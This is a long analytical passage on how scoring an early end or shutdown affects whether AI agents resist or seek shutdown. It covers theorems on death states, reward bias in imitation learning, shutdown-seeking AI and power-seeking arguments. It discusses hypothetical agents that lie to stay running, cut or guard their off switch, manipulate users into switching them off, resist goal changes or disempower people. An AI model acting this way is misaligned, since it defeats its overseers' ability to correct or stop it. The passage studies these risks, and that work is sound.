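One could also model death as a state that the agent enters and never leaves, receiving the same percept for ever. The modeller must then choose a reward for being dead. The paper's Theorem 5 shows that missing probability is equivalent to a death state with a reward of exactly zero. The proof assigns an environment's missing probability to a new "death percept" worth 0, which then repeats for ever. Histories without the death percept keep their probabilities and rewards, and each step with it adds zero to the expected total. Each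 way of behaving therefore has the same expected total reward in both environments, so an agent that maximises this total will act identically in both. In the example above, if the two percepts carry rewards of 1 and 0.5, the expected next reward is 0.65 with or without the death percept.

Whether zero is a good or a bad score depends on the other rewards. Two further theorems cover an agent that already knows the true probabilities of its environment:

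- **Theorem 7.** If rewards are bounded and never negative, the agent will not take an action that leads to certain, immediate death. Such an action is worth 0. The proof assumes that some available action is worth something other than 0, and with these rewards that can only be more than 0.
- **Theorem 8.** If rewards are bounded and always negative, the agent will take an action that leads to certain, immediate death whenever it has one. Every other action leaves some chance of a further negative reward, so 0 is the best score available.

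Subtracting 1 from every reward (c = −1 in the earlier notation) turns a range of 0 to 1 into a range of −1 to 0. Death goes from the worst possible outcome to the best, but the agent still ranks equally long lives the same way. Martin and colleagues call the result surprising because such a shift makes no difference in the standard setting, where the probabilities add up to 1 and no history ends early.

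The theorems leave some cases unresolved. The paper introduces Theorem 8 as covering rewards that are zero or negative, but the theorem requires them to be negative. This matters for a program that loses a point per lie. If it can be sure of never lying again, staying on is worth 0, the same as death, and it has no reason to seek shutdown. Theorem 7 also doesn't address risk-taking. In Wyeth and Hutter's example of a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2, always acting safely was better. If we raise the risky reward to 4, always taking the risk has an expected total of 4/3, compared with 1 for safety. An agent with only positive rewards may therefore shorten its life if the reward for the risk is high enough.

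Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device. An agent that prefers death but lacks the skill to bring it about would keep working, then destroy itself once it became competent enough. Nobody would have to specify in advance which abilities are too dangerous. They add that a suicidal agent would itself be a risk and that it would be hard to design a safe way for it to destroy itself. They also warn that no computer can run the agents in their theorems, so real systems may behave differently. Even within the theory, an agent that has to learn about its environment can come to underestimate its risk of death.

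### Rewards that make an agent linger or quit

The same effect appears in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Training usually runs in episodes that end when the program finishes its task or fails, and by convention everything after the end counts as zero. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) questions the usual view that this zero carries "no information". The zero makes ending look worse than it should when all rewards are positive, and better than it should when they are all negative. The paper also says that adding the same constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. That is true if every episode lasts equally long, but not if the program can affect when an episode ends.

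Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found this bias in a popular way of teaching programs to imitate an expert. One network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a move came from the expert rather than the learner, and the learner's reward rises with D. A common formula for the reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative. Since ending the episode is valued at zero, the learner gains from every extra step, however poor its imitation.

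Their smallest example has two places, A and B, and a goal. The expert goes from A to B and then to the goal. A learner could instead go from A to B, back to A, to B again and only then to the goal. The paper works out the rewards on this longer route:

- The move from A to B makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the learner's, so D is 1/2 and the reward is about 0.30, using logarithms to base 10.
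- The move back to A earns roughly nothing, because the expert never makes it.
- The move from B to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves but only a quarter of the learner's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is about 0.48.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the detour earns a total reward of about 1.06 and the direct route about 0.77. The learner therefore earns more by taking the detour, even though its reward is supposed to measure how well it copies an expert who never takes it.

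Kostrikov and colleagues also tested what a robot learns when such rewards carry no information about the expert. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it gets into a bad position. They fixed the discriminator's output at 1/2 for every move, so the learner saw no demonstrations and received the same positive reward at each step. It still reached scores of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's. A utility function containing only the added constant was enough to teach the robot to stay upright.

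The alternative formula, log(D), is never positive, so the learner loses reward at every step and tends instead to end the episode early. This suits a task that the robot should finish quickly, but not one in which it has to keep its balance.

Their remedy is to have the program learn the value of the end instead of setting it to zero. They mark the state after the end with an extra label and include it in the demonstrations, so the discriminator can estimate whether the expert would reach it. They tried this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as few frames as possible. With the always-positive reward and no special treatment of the end, the arm failed completely to match the human demonstrators, even after 600 demonstrations. With a learned value for the end, it learned the tasks quickly.

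Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, named the two effects "survival bias" and "termination bias" and worked out when a learner will prefer to prolong an episode. Suppose it earns R for each move the expert would make and 0 for any other, and one more expert move will end the episode. It can take R now and finish, or alternate for ever between a wrong move and a right one. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, the了second option is worth γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + …, which is more than R when γ is above about 0.618, and engineers normally set γ close to 1.

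Jena and colleagues object to the earlier remedy because an episode may end in several ways. In one of their test tasks, the program has to open a red door and then a blue one, but the episode ends when the blue door opens, even if the red one is still closed. If the program learns a high value for having reached the end, it may open the blue door at once. In three tasks of this kind, their version of the remedy and the always-negative reward both led to inferior behaviour. They got better results with a reward that can be positive or negative, log(D) − log(1 − D). Kostrikov and colleagues had found that this formula can also make learners quit early, because at the start of training the discriminator easily tells the learner's behaviour from the expert's and most rewards are negative. The proof in favour of the formula assumes a perfect discriminator that always gives expert moves a positive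 reward, so it does not cover that early phase.

A stopping score can therefore depend on how the history ends as well as when. The designer of the help-desk program might want it to accept being switched off by the librarian but to avoid crashing through its own mistakes. The designer would then need to give these two kinds of stopping different scores.

The added constant causes a different difficulty when programs learn their rewards from human judgements. People watch pairs of short clips and choose the behaviour they prefer, and the program looks for rewards that would explain their choices. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out that when the two clips are equally long, adding a constant to the reward at every step raises both totals by the same amount, so the rewards explain the choices exactly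 as well as before. The choices therefore can't be used to work out the constant, although it can determine whether the program gets more reward by ending the episode or by continuing it.

The experiment compared two ways of using what a program had learned, across 1,080 training runs on small grid worlds. The program could treat the learned numbers as rewards to accumulate, or it could take the action with the highest number at each step. Adding a constant to the numbers affects only the program that accumulates them. That program has no reason to end the episode if its path can return to where it started with a net gain, but it does have a reason if every such loop makes a loss. The two methods performed differently in 75 of the runs, and in 73 of these the difference was in the direction this reasoning predicted.

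Knox and colleagues recommend including clips that run past the end of an episode, with each step after the end worth zero. People's choices then carry some information about how continuing compares with having stopped. Including these clips brought the learned numbers closer to the right level, but the program still often had an arbitrary bias towards or against ending.

Companies use similar human judgements to fine-tune chatbots. The methods that Knox and colleagues examined score each reply separately, so adding a constant raises the score of every possible reply equally and doesn't change the chatbot's behaviour. If a chatbot were trained to accumulate reward over a whole conversation, the constant could make it drag conversations out or cut them short.

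### The price of another year of life

Economists need the same constant to work out how much to spend on staying alive. In the United States, health care rose from 5.2 percent of total resources in 1950 to 15.4 percent in 2000. *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (Hall and Jones, 2007) examines whether this growth was a reasonable response to rising incomes. In its simplest model, a person's lifetime utility is life expectancy multiplied by utility per year. The person divides income between consumption, which makes each year better, and health care, which adds years. The model sets utility after death at zero.

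They credit the economist Sherwin Rosen with observing in 1988 that this makes the level of yearly utility matter. In most of economics, adding a constant to utility changes no choices, but here it makes an extra year more valuable relative to extra consumption. In their main version, utility per year is b − 1/x, where x is yearly consumption and b is the constant. Without b, every year would have negative utility and a shorter life would be better, as in Theorem 8.

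At x = 1, one more unit of consumption adds about one unit of utility, so an extra year of life is worth b − 1 units of consumption. A person with b = 2 would give up one year's consumption for another year of life, while a person with b = 3 would give up two years' consumption. But both would spread a given budget over a life of fixed length in exactly the same way.

Hall and Jones based a realistic b on how people trade money against the risk of death, which economists summarise as the value of a statistical life. If 1,000 people each pay $2,000 to reduce their risk of dying by one in a thousand, together they pay $2 million to prevent one expected death. Published estimates ranged from about $2 million to $9 million or more. A value of $3 million for people in their late thirties gives b = 26.00, and a value of $5 million gives b = 42.70. With the $5 million value, optimal health spending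 in the model for 2000 is 28 percent of GDP, almost double what the country spent.

That recommendation depends heavily on a number that cannot be inferred from choices within a fixed lifespan. Hall and Jones could estimate b because people regularly accept small risks of death for money or pay to avoid them. To infer an AI agent's stopping score from its behaviour, one would likewise have to observe it choosing between histories of different lengths.

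In another model, Jones writes that economists are free to give death any utility they like, and chooses zero. This is consistent with the claim that the value of stopping is decisive, because what matters is the gap between the utility of being alive and that of being dead. Adding 10 to both leaves the gap unchanged, so a modeller can fix one for convenience but must then set the other so that the gap is correct.

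In his example, an agent is deciding whether to do research that will probably raise its consumption but might kill it. Suppose success raises consumption from 1 to 1.1, the risk of death is 1 percent, and utility is again b − 1/x, where b is a constant. Research has an expected utility of 0.99 × (b − 1/1.1), or 0.99b − 0.9, and not doing it has a utility of b − 1. With the same benefits, risk and taste for consumption, the agent does the research if b is less than 10 and declines if b is more than 10.

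### Making shutdown the goal

If a low stopping score makes an agent resist shutdown, a designer might try a very high one. In the ten-step example, suppose the program earns one point for each honest answer and a bonus of 6 if the librarian switches it off early. Telling the truth then scores 10 and lying scores 9, so the program tells the truth. With a bonus below 5, it would still lie.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building agents whose only final goal is to shut down. Such an agent would normally be useless, because it would press its off switch at once. They therefore suggest blocking its access to the switch until it has done some work. For example, people could put the switch in a safe with a cryptographic lock and open it once the agent has finished its tasks. If the agent learned to hack, it would open the safe and shut itself down instead of using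 its new skill against people.

They see three advantages:

- Shutdown is easier to describe than human flourishing. A designer could define it as computing power falling below a threshold, and could train the agent by rewarding it whenever it presses a shutdown button.
- The agent has less reason to go to extremes. An agent told to make a thousand paperclips can never be quite certain that it has succeeded, so it may keep counting them and making spares. One that shuts down successfully cannot keep checking. An agent that is still thinking also knows that it has not yet shut down.
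- The goal works as a tripwire. If designers arrange the obstacles so that only a dangerous ability can overcome them, an agent that acquires the ability will shut down, and its designers will know that something has gone wrong.

The main objection, which Soares and colleagues raised in 2015, is that the agent will manipulate people into switching it off. An agent asked for cute pictures of animals might produce disturbing ones until its users give up. Goldstein and Robinson reply that people can learn from this failure, switch the agent off, change its surroundings so that misbehaving no longer helps it reach its goal, and try again. For instance, people could shut the agent down slowly, first cutting its computing power until it can do almost nothing but has not yet reached its goal. Goldstein and Robinson argue that a critic can defeat the proposal only by showing that nobody can design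 suitable obstacles.

This answer works well for disturbing pictures, but less well for damage that people cannot undo. Normally an agent that threatens people risks being switched off, which gives it a reason not to. A shutdown-seeking agent has no such reason, because it wants to be switched off. If a serious attack would get it switched off sooner than doing its work would, attacking serves its goal better. The tripwire works only if the agent finds a harmless way to shut down before it finds a harmful one.

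Constant shutdowns might also make these agents so unhelpful that companies would build more dangerous ones instead. Goldstein and Robinson suggest using shutdown-seeking agents to test a development process, then using the same process to build agents with other goals for customers. They acknowledge that the customers' agents would not have the tripwire.

The agent might also build helpers that do not want to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to be careful, since it would have the same trouble controlling its helpers that people have controlling it. But its goal gives it a reason to control them only if they might prevent its own shutdown, and no reason to care what they do afterwards.

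Much also depends on what the agent counts as shutting down. If it wants to shut down only temporarily, it may first set up defences to stop people from destroying it while it is off. If training leaves it wanting to shut down as many times as possible, it has a reason to make sure someone keeps switching it back on. If it regards all its copies as itself, it may try to destroy every one of them, and Goldstein and Robinson mention that it might try to destroy the whole world to be sure. It may also come to value pressing the shutdown button instead of shutting down, and disconnect the button so that it can keep pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson suggest addressing this last problem with Martin and colleagues' negative rewards, which could instil the goal more deeply. The imitation experiments suggest that this remedy has a limit, because learners that lost reward at every step tended to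 take the quickest ending, including the wrong door.

An agent might also fear that its first attempt at shutdown will fail and that people will never allow a second, which would give it a reason to disempower them before trying. Goldstein and Robinson answer that fighting humanity is a much less reliable route to shutdown than pressing the switch, and that people who notice the agent fighting them can give it the shutdown it wants. This answer is persuasive when the agent can reach the switch, but the proposal gets useful work out of the agent by keeping the switch out of reach.

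Making shutdown the goal also changes how the agent values its own conduct. With a point per honest answer and a bonus for shutdown, the help-desk program still values honesty. If shutdown is its only goal, it will be honest only when honesty gets it switched off sooner or more reliably. It is also not neutral about how long it runs. Goldstein and Robinson concede that a shutdown-seeking agent may resist attempts to replace its goal, because a different goal would make shutdown less likely.

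## Maximising right actions compared with following a rule at each step

Suppose a designer wants the help-desk program to value honesty for its own sake, and not as a way to reach the off switch. At least four goals fit that description, so the designer still has to choose one. The goals differ in whether they give the program a reason to survive and whether it would lie to do so.

### Four goals about one's own conduct

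In the ten-step example, the program can tell the truth and stop after four honest answers, or lie once and then give nine honest answers.

| Goal | Does the program want to keep running? | Would it lie to keep running? |
|---|---|---|
| As many as possible: give the most honest answers it can | Yes | Yes, if the lie leads to at least two extra honest answers |
| All ten: give ten honest answers, with an early stop counted as failure | Yes, while success is still possible | No, because a lie is also a failure |
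| No lies: never lie while it is running | It doesn't mind, if it is sure it will stay honest | No |
| Honest now: make the present answer honest | It has no stake in later steps | No |

A program with the all-ten goal has a reason to stay on, but lying cannot help it succeed. Suppose it scores 1 for ten honest answers and 0 for anything else. If it is certain to be shut down after a true answer, telling the truth and lying both score 0, and it has no preference between them. If there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that the librarian will relent and let it finish, telling the truth has an expected score of up to 0.01, while lying still scores 0. The program will therefore look for ways to stay on that don't involve lying. That may not reassure the librarian, since a rule against lying does not forbid cutting the cable to the off switch.

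With the no-lies goal, a history scores 1 if it contains no lies, however short it is. Like the program that loses a point per lie, a program with this goal prefers to stop early if it expects that it might lie later. If it has a one-in-ten chance of lying at each of steps 5 to 10, its chance of telling no lies in those six steps is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. It might then honestly ask the librarian to switch it off, but it would not lie to get switched off, because one lie would reduce its score to 0.

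None of this matters under the honest-now goal. Suppose the librarian offers an update that will make the program lie from Wednesday onwards. A program with the no-lies goal has a reason to refuse, but one with the honest-now goal can accept, provided that accepting is not itself a lie. The honest-now program has a reason to survive only until it finishes the answer it is giving.

### Breaking one promise to keep five

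The difference between maximising right actions and following a rule is also central to a puzzle in ethics. Deontologists hold that some kinds of act are wrong even when they would have better results. On this view, I should not break a promise merely to stop five other people from breaking theirs. That can seem odd, because if broken promises are bad, five are surely worse than one. The usual answer is that the rule requires each of us to keep our own promises, not to minimise the number of broken promises in the world.

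This answer doesn't help when all the promises are mine. Suppose I have promised to help a neighbour move house on Saturday, and I expect to be so tired afterwards that I will break five promises next week. If I let my neighbour down, I will break one promise instead of five. The philosopher Christa Johnson calls this kind of problem the intrapersonal paradox of deontology because the conflict lies within one person's life.

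A better answer is that the rule applies to each act when I come to do it. My neighbour has a claim on me on Saturday, and the fact that I will owe something to five other people later doesn't cancel it. Next week the rule will apply to those promises too, and I can still keep them. Robert Nozick drew a similar distinction between treating rights as limits on what one may do and a "utilitarianism of rights", in which the goal is to minimise the total number of violations.

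This answer is most convincing when I can still choose whether to keep the later promises. If Saturday's work would leave me physically unable to keep them, then going to help is part of how I break them. Both options then go against the rule, and it seems reasonable to compare how many promises each would break. The answer also has a drawback, since it forbids one small lie now even to prevent a thousand serious lies of my own.

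The program that loses a point per lie is on the counting side of this dispute. When it expected to lie more than once in the remaining steps, it told a lie to get itself switched off. This is like the promise case, with shutdown preventing the later breaches. The program that earns a point per honest answer lies to stay on. A program that treats honesty as a rule for each answer doesn't lie for either purpose.

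An agent that follows a rule at each step can still care about following it in the future. People who take promises seriously set an alarm so that they don't oversleep and break one. The honest-now goal alone gives no reason to take such precautions, but an agent that follows a rule now can also want to avoid breaking it later, using only permitted means.

Some rules also require more future action than others. A ban on lying requires nothing of a program that has been switched off. But a program that has promised a reader an answer on Tuesday cannot keep that promise if the library switches it off on Monday. The promise gives the program a reason to last until Tuesday, or to ask the reader to release it from the promise.

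### Robots that twitch and wiggle

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, explained why an agent that maximises a utility function will not necessarily want to survive. So even if any rational agent maximises a utility function, it does not follow that any rational agent will want to survive. The premise that rational agents maximise a utility function draws on coherence arguments, which say that an agent that does not maximise expected utility is following a strategy that some other strategy beats.

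Shah's example is a robot that constantly twitches. Like any behaviour, twitching maximises some utility function. Shah uses U(h, a), which equals 1 if the robot's rule of behaviour would choose action a after history h, and 0 otherwise, so the robot gets 1 at every step. Yet the robot hardly seems to want anything, and the same is true of an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with "A".

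A commenter on the post objected that a twitching robot might try to gain control of resources, since it could not twitch if it broke down. Shah replied that the robot is not trying to make future twitches likely. It might be a random number generator wired to some motors. If it breaks down one day, we can say that it was maximising a function that assigned a value of 1 to breaking down at exactly that moment.

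The objection reveals a gap in the original construction. If the robot adds up its points and its history can end, it may have a reason to survive. It would lose one point by holding still for a step to avoid a breakdown, but it might gain many later. Shah acknowledged that he had assumed the history would never end.

In another function from the same discussion, a twitch now is worth 1, a twitch at the next step 1/3, the one after that 1/9, and so on. All the later twitches together are worth at most 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2, so the robot never gives up a twitch now for later ones. It still prefers a longer life if that doesn't require missing a twitch. The commenter added that if something prevented it from twitching, it would do whatever let it start again soonest. An honest program with these weights would never lie to stay on, but it might guard its switch between readers.

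Someone who knew only that the robot twitches could not tell whether it would ignore a coming breakdown, skip a twitch now to prevent it, or prevent it only if that didn't require skipping a twitch now.

Shah agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot, and he expects an agent with an explicitly written utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that someone can write down must be fairly simple. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* argues that coherence still pushes agents towards pursuing goals. But a program could be perfectly coherent in pursuing the no-lies goal. Another critic objected that training would eliminate preferences for pointless behaviour, since developers grade AI systems on results. That may be true, but it is a claim about how developers train their systems and doesn't follow from the mathematics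 of utility.

Byrnes described a similar robot in the comments on his post *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), which separates preferences about future states from all other preferences. He imagined an agent that wiggles its arm in every possible situation. He said he would not call it consequentialist, meaning guided by the results of its actions, but suspected that a commenter would, because the "consequence" of the agent's policy is that the arm wiggles.

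The commenter answered that the term describes a decision process better than an agent. Someone who writes code to make a robot wiggle probably picks the code partly for its results. But the code compares no options, so asking whether it chooses by results makes no sense. Byrnes replied that he had been talking about whether agents that do search through plans choose them for their long-term consequences. Byrnes and the commenter still classified cases differently because the commenter also counted short-term consequences.

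On either view, the arm-wiggler has no reason to protect itself, because it does not act for reasons. But a shopkeeper who wants a waving arm in the window will choose a sturdy arm over one that falls off within a week. Selecting agents for their results can therefore produce agents that last, even if none of them values its own continued existence.

In later comments on the same post, Byrnes wrote that instrumental convergence depends only on having preferences purely about future states, whether or not those preferences refer to the agent itself. The goal of giving as many honest answers as possible is a problem for this claim, because it concerns what the program does along the way, yet gives the program a reason to survive. One could restate the goal as a preference about the final number of honest answers, but then the distinction between preferences about future states and preferences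 about actions along the way no longer predicts which agents will resist shutdown.

### How many goals favour survival

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) examines whether utility functions that favour survival are more common than those that don't, for goals that attach rewards to states. Its result that most such goals favour keeping more states within reach uses "most" in a weak sense. As Thorstad explains, it means that at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour the option with more states ahead as favour the other option. The result also requires the larger set of possibilities to contain a relabelled copy of the smaller one.

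Turner later extended the argument to goals about whole histories. His example is an agent that watches a black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips pixel 1 first, it "dies", and its later moves don't change the image. If it flips pixel 2 first, it keeps control.

In a small version with four pixels and three moves, an agent that dies on the first move can see only one sequence of images. An agent that flips pixel 2 first has two more moves with four choices each, so it can produce 4 × 4 = 16 sequences.

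| What the goal ranks | Possibilities after flipping pixel 1 ("death") | Possibilities after flipping pixel 2 | Result of shuffling the utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sequence of images | 1 | 16 | Survival is at least as good in 16/17 of cases or more |
| The final image, with living and dead versions counted separately | 1 | 7 | Survival is at least as good in 7/8 of cases or more |
| The sequence of moves and images | 16 | 16 | Neither option has an advantage |

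The first fraction is easy to check. If we randomly assign 17 different utilities to 17 sequences, the dead agent's sequence has a 1 in 17 chance of getting the highest. The second row applies to a model in which the agent stays in its final state forever and maximises its average reward, so only the final state matters.

The difference between these rows grows quickly with time. Turner's example runs for 50 steps. With four pixels, a surviving agent can produce 4⁴⁹ (about 3 × 10²⁹) sequences of images, but still at most 16 final images. An arbitrary goal about the whole sequence is therefore much more likely to favour survival than an arbitrary goal about the final image.

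A commenter under Byrnes's post read Turner as showing that preferences over histories lead to more power-seeking than preferences over states. This is true for histories of observations, but if the goal can also depend on the agent's own actions, as in the last row, survival no longer has an advantage. Turner concluded that the best behaviour for an arbitrary goal of this kind will tend to look like random twitching.

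Turner's result for goals about one's own actions depends on letting a dead agent act, so it doesn't show that such goals usually give no reason to survive. The agent in the last row has 16 possibilities after "death" only because it goes on choosing pixels. Its choices no longer affect the image, but the goal still ranks them, so the agent is more like someone pressing the buttons of an unplugged machine than someone who has died. If death means taking no more actions, only one history follows flipping pixel 1, and the count is again 16 to 1 in favour of survival.

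Neither count applies well to the no-lies goal. The fractions in the table cover goals on which survival is *at least as good*, so they include goals that are neutral about it. Turner notes that survival is strictly better under almost all utility functions over observations. This is because arbitrary functions rarely give two histories exactly the same value, whereas a rule against lying is designed to give every honest history the same value, whatever its length.

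The effect can appear in practice when values are arbitrary. A commenter on Turner's result pointed to chess programs that score positions at random. Versions that look further ahead consistently beat versions that look less far ahead. The highest random score tends to lie on a branch with many positions, so the program favours moves that leave it more options, and having more options is useful in chess.

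### Swapping rewards after training

Developers don't choose an AI system's goal at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore asked what happens if we count only the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training. They built on work by Turner and Tadepalli, who had extended the earlier results from optimal agents to agents that make decisions in many other ways.

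Several goals can fit the same training. In the video game CoinRun, an agent is trained to reach a coin that is always at the end of the level. The goals of getting the coin and reaching the end produce the same behaviour unless the coin is moved. When researchers moved it in an earlier experiment, the trained agent ignored the coin and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. They put it in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, but can't reach any state it visited in training. Its training behaviour doesn't restrict the rewards of these new states, so swapping those rewards produces another reward function that fits the training equally well.

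Suppose one such goal gives a reward of 12 for the shutdown state and 1 for each step spent in a particular room. The agent can stay in the room forever but receives the shutdown reward only once. With a discount factor of 0.9, the room is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, the room is worth 120 and shutdown is worth 1, so the agent stays in the room.

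The same swap works for any other room the agent can keep returning to, if the discount factor is high enough, and each room produces a different goal. With n such rooms, there are at least n goals that favour carrying on for every goal that favours shutdown. The share that favours carrying on is therefore at least n/(n + 1), which is nine-tenths for nine rooms.

This argument relies on the agent receiving the shutdown reward only once. In the model by Turner and colleagues, the agent stays in the shutdown state and receives its reward at every step. This difference changes the agent's choice in Thorstad's example, where the shutdown reward is 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, receiving 3 at every step is worth 30. Entering the left-hand room, which gives nothing at first and then 2 at every step, is worth 18, so the agent shuts down. If it would receive the 3 only once, the agent enters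 the room.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative. Suppose instead that the room gives a reward of −1 at each step and shutdown gives −5 once. The room is worth −10, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the two rewards makes the room worth −50 and shutdown −1, so the agent prefers shutdown even more strongly. The theorem therefore depends on the stopping score, which here is zero for every step after the agent enters the shutdown state. The theorem does not cover a program that loses a point for each lie and gains nothing for telling the truth.

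The theorem also requires that the agent never visited the shutdown state in training. If the library had regularly switched the program off during training and rewarded it for accepting this, the theorem would not apply. Krakovna and Kramar list most of these conditions as simplifying assumptions and call for work that relaxes them. Their result is best read as a warning about agents that collect rewards and face a kind of shutdown not covered in training.

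### What a count of goals can establish

One of Thorstad's objections to the 2021 theorem is that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. This objection does not apply to the claim about survival, but his other two do.

One replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave the network, and each state is something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most shufflings of the rewards favour entering it. A defender of the theorem could accept this, but then designers could make agents safe by giving them a Dreamland. Or the defender could say that a sophisticated agent would value all these states similarly because they are much alike. But then we can infer little from the number of states about what the agent will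 choose, including in the original case with a single shutdown state.

I think the second reply is more plausible, and it limits what the theorem can show. Turner's action histories include their own version of Dreamland, because the "dead" agent's ineffective moves give it as many possibilities as the living agent has. Whether survival leads to more possible outcomes than death depends on which differences the modeller treats as distinct outcomes.

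Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on shuffled versions of them. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most ways of shuffling the values would rank a crime highest, yet he is hardly more likely to commit one. Likewise, the fact that many goals favour survival doesn't show that an agent which accepts shutdown has its goal by luck.

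Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this by counting only goals that fit an agent's training. But they still treat all of those goals as equally likely, which is the kind of assumption Thorstad doubts. His example also has a weakness, because we have much more evidence about how people come to dislike robbery than about how an AI system will extend what it learned in training to a new kind of shutdown.

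The philosopher Dmitri Gallow reaches a more mixed conclusion in "Instrumental Divergence". According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. But he argues that disempowering people might close off options, for example by leaving the agent fewer others to interact with. He also points out that tending to preserve options is different from tending to make them as likely as possible to remain. An agent might avoid a choice that would certainly end its existence, yet not take every available precaution against shutdown.

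Thorstad reads Gallow as showing, more broadly, that we cannot predict dangerous power-seeking without substantial assumptions about what an agent wants. The same is true of predicting whether an agent will try to survive. Elliott Thornley's theorems about shutdown, for instance, start from conditions on an agent's preferences, not a count of possible goals. For the help-desk program, it matters much more whether training has taught it to collect honest answers or to avoid lies than how many other goals it might have learned.

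## When a history that ends early has no defined utility

Every goal so far has assigned a number to every history, including those that stop early. Suppose instead that the designer of the help-desk program considers only full ten-step histories, awards one point for each honest answer in them, and leaves the value of shorter histories undefined. Lying once and then running for all ten steps is worth 9, but telling the truth and stopping after step 4 has no defined value.

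An undefined utility is different from a utility of zero. If the short history scored 0, the program would prefer a history scoring 9 to it, and would prefer it to one scoring −1. An undefined utility is also different from indifference about length. A program with the no-lies goal is indifferent between a short honest history and a long one because it gives them the same value, so a small improvement to either would break the tie. If the short history's utility is undefined, improving the long one still gives the program no preference between them. A long history with ten honest answers is better than one with nine, but the short history is not better than, worse than or equal to either. Decision theorists call this a preferential gap. No single number can represent it, because that number would have to equal both 9 and 10.

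The program still has to do something when the librarian asks her question, so its choice will depend on a rule outside the utility function. If it considers only options that have a value, it lies. If it may take any option that no other option beats, it may either lie or tell the truth, and it needs some further way to choose, perhaps a coin toss. If its instructions are to tell the truth when in doubt, it tells the truth. The designer may not have chosen any of these rules on purpose. For example, someone who leaves the missing steps blank in a spreadsheet and then adds up the row has scored those steps as zero, perhaps without meaning to.

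### Death, ignorance or renormalising

This gap arises in AIXI because some of its hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history. Each hypothesis is a computer program, and no algorithm can identify all the programs that will stop predicting partway through. Theorists therefore can't simply remove these programs and have to decide what an incomplete prediction means. Wyeth and Hutter consider three answers.

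To see how they differ, suppose the help-desk program has given two of its ten answers, both honest. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to finishing with ten honest answers, and 0.3 to finishing with four honest answers and six lies. Its forecast does not cover the remaining 0.2.

If the gap means death, the history ends here with probability 0.2, and the designer must assign a utility to a history of two honest answers. If each missing step scores zero, that utility is 2, and the expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.6. Wyeth and Hutter prove that exactly one assignment of probabilities fits this interpretation. Each history that ends early receives the probability missing at that point, so the total is 1 and the agent can maximise expected utility as usual.

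If the gap means ignorance, the history goes on but the program cannot say how. It might end with anything from two honest answers to ten. One cautious way to value such a forecast is the Choquet integral, which assumes the worst continuation. For each level of utility, it takes the probability that the program can count on reaching that level, and it includes a broken-off history only if every possible continuation would reach it. It then adds up these probabilities over all levels. For utilities that are never negative, the formula is

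∮ U dν = ∫₀^∞ ν(U ≥ b) db,

where ν(U ≥ b) is the probability the program can count on for a utility of at least b. In the example, the program is sure of at least two honest answers, because it has already given them. It can count on between two and four with probability 0.8, and on anything above four with probability 0.5. The integral is therefore 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.5 = 6.6.

The third treatment is to renormalise, which means dropping the missing 0.2 and scaling up the remaining probabilities so they sum to 1. They become 0.625 and 0.375, and the forecast is worth 0.625 × 10 + 0.375 × 4 = 7.75.

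The death and ignorance treatments both gave 6.6 because the worst thing the program can do at a missing step is lie, which earns 0, the same as being dead. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two treatments always agree if rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward. In general, they can differ. The value of the worst continuation is only one of many scores a designer might give to an early end, and it could never reproduce, for example, a bonus for shutdown.

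An agent may have no best plan even if every history has a utility. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that is rewarded only the first time it takes a certain action, with a reward of 1 − 1/t if it does so at step t. The agent can always get a slightly larger reward by waiting one more step, but it gets nothing if it waits for ever. They exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to utility.

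### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter's earlier example, the "perilous" environment, shows how much depends on this choice. Action 1 is safe and yields 1, while action 2 yields 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the history first.

An agent that always chooses action 1 gets 1 under every treatment, since its history never breaks off. An agent that always chooses action 2 has a 2⁻ᵗ chance of receiving the reward at step t. Discounting gives that step a weight of 2⁻ᵗ as well, and multiplying each chance by its weight gives 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. The weights of all the steps add up to 1, so on average a third of the total weight falls on steps at which the agent collects its 2, and two-thirds falls on missing steps. If each missing step scores d, always choosing action 2 is worth

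2 × 1/3 + d × 2/3.

| Treatment of the break | Score of a missing step | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, scored as zero | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | Action 1 |
| Ignorance, worst continuation | 1 | 1 | 4/3 | Action 2 |
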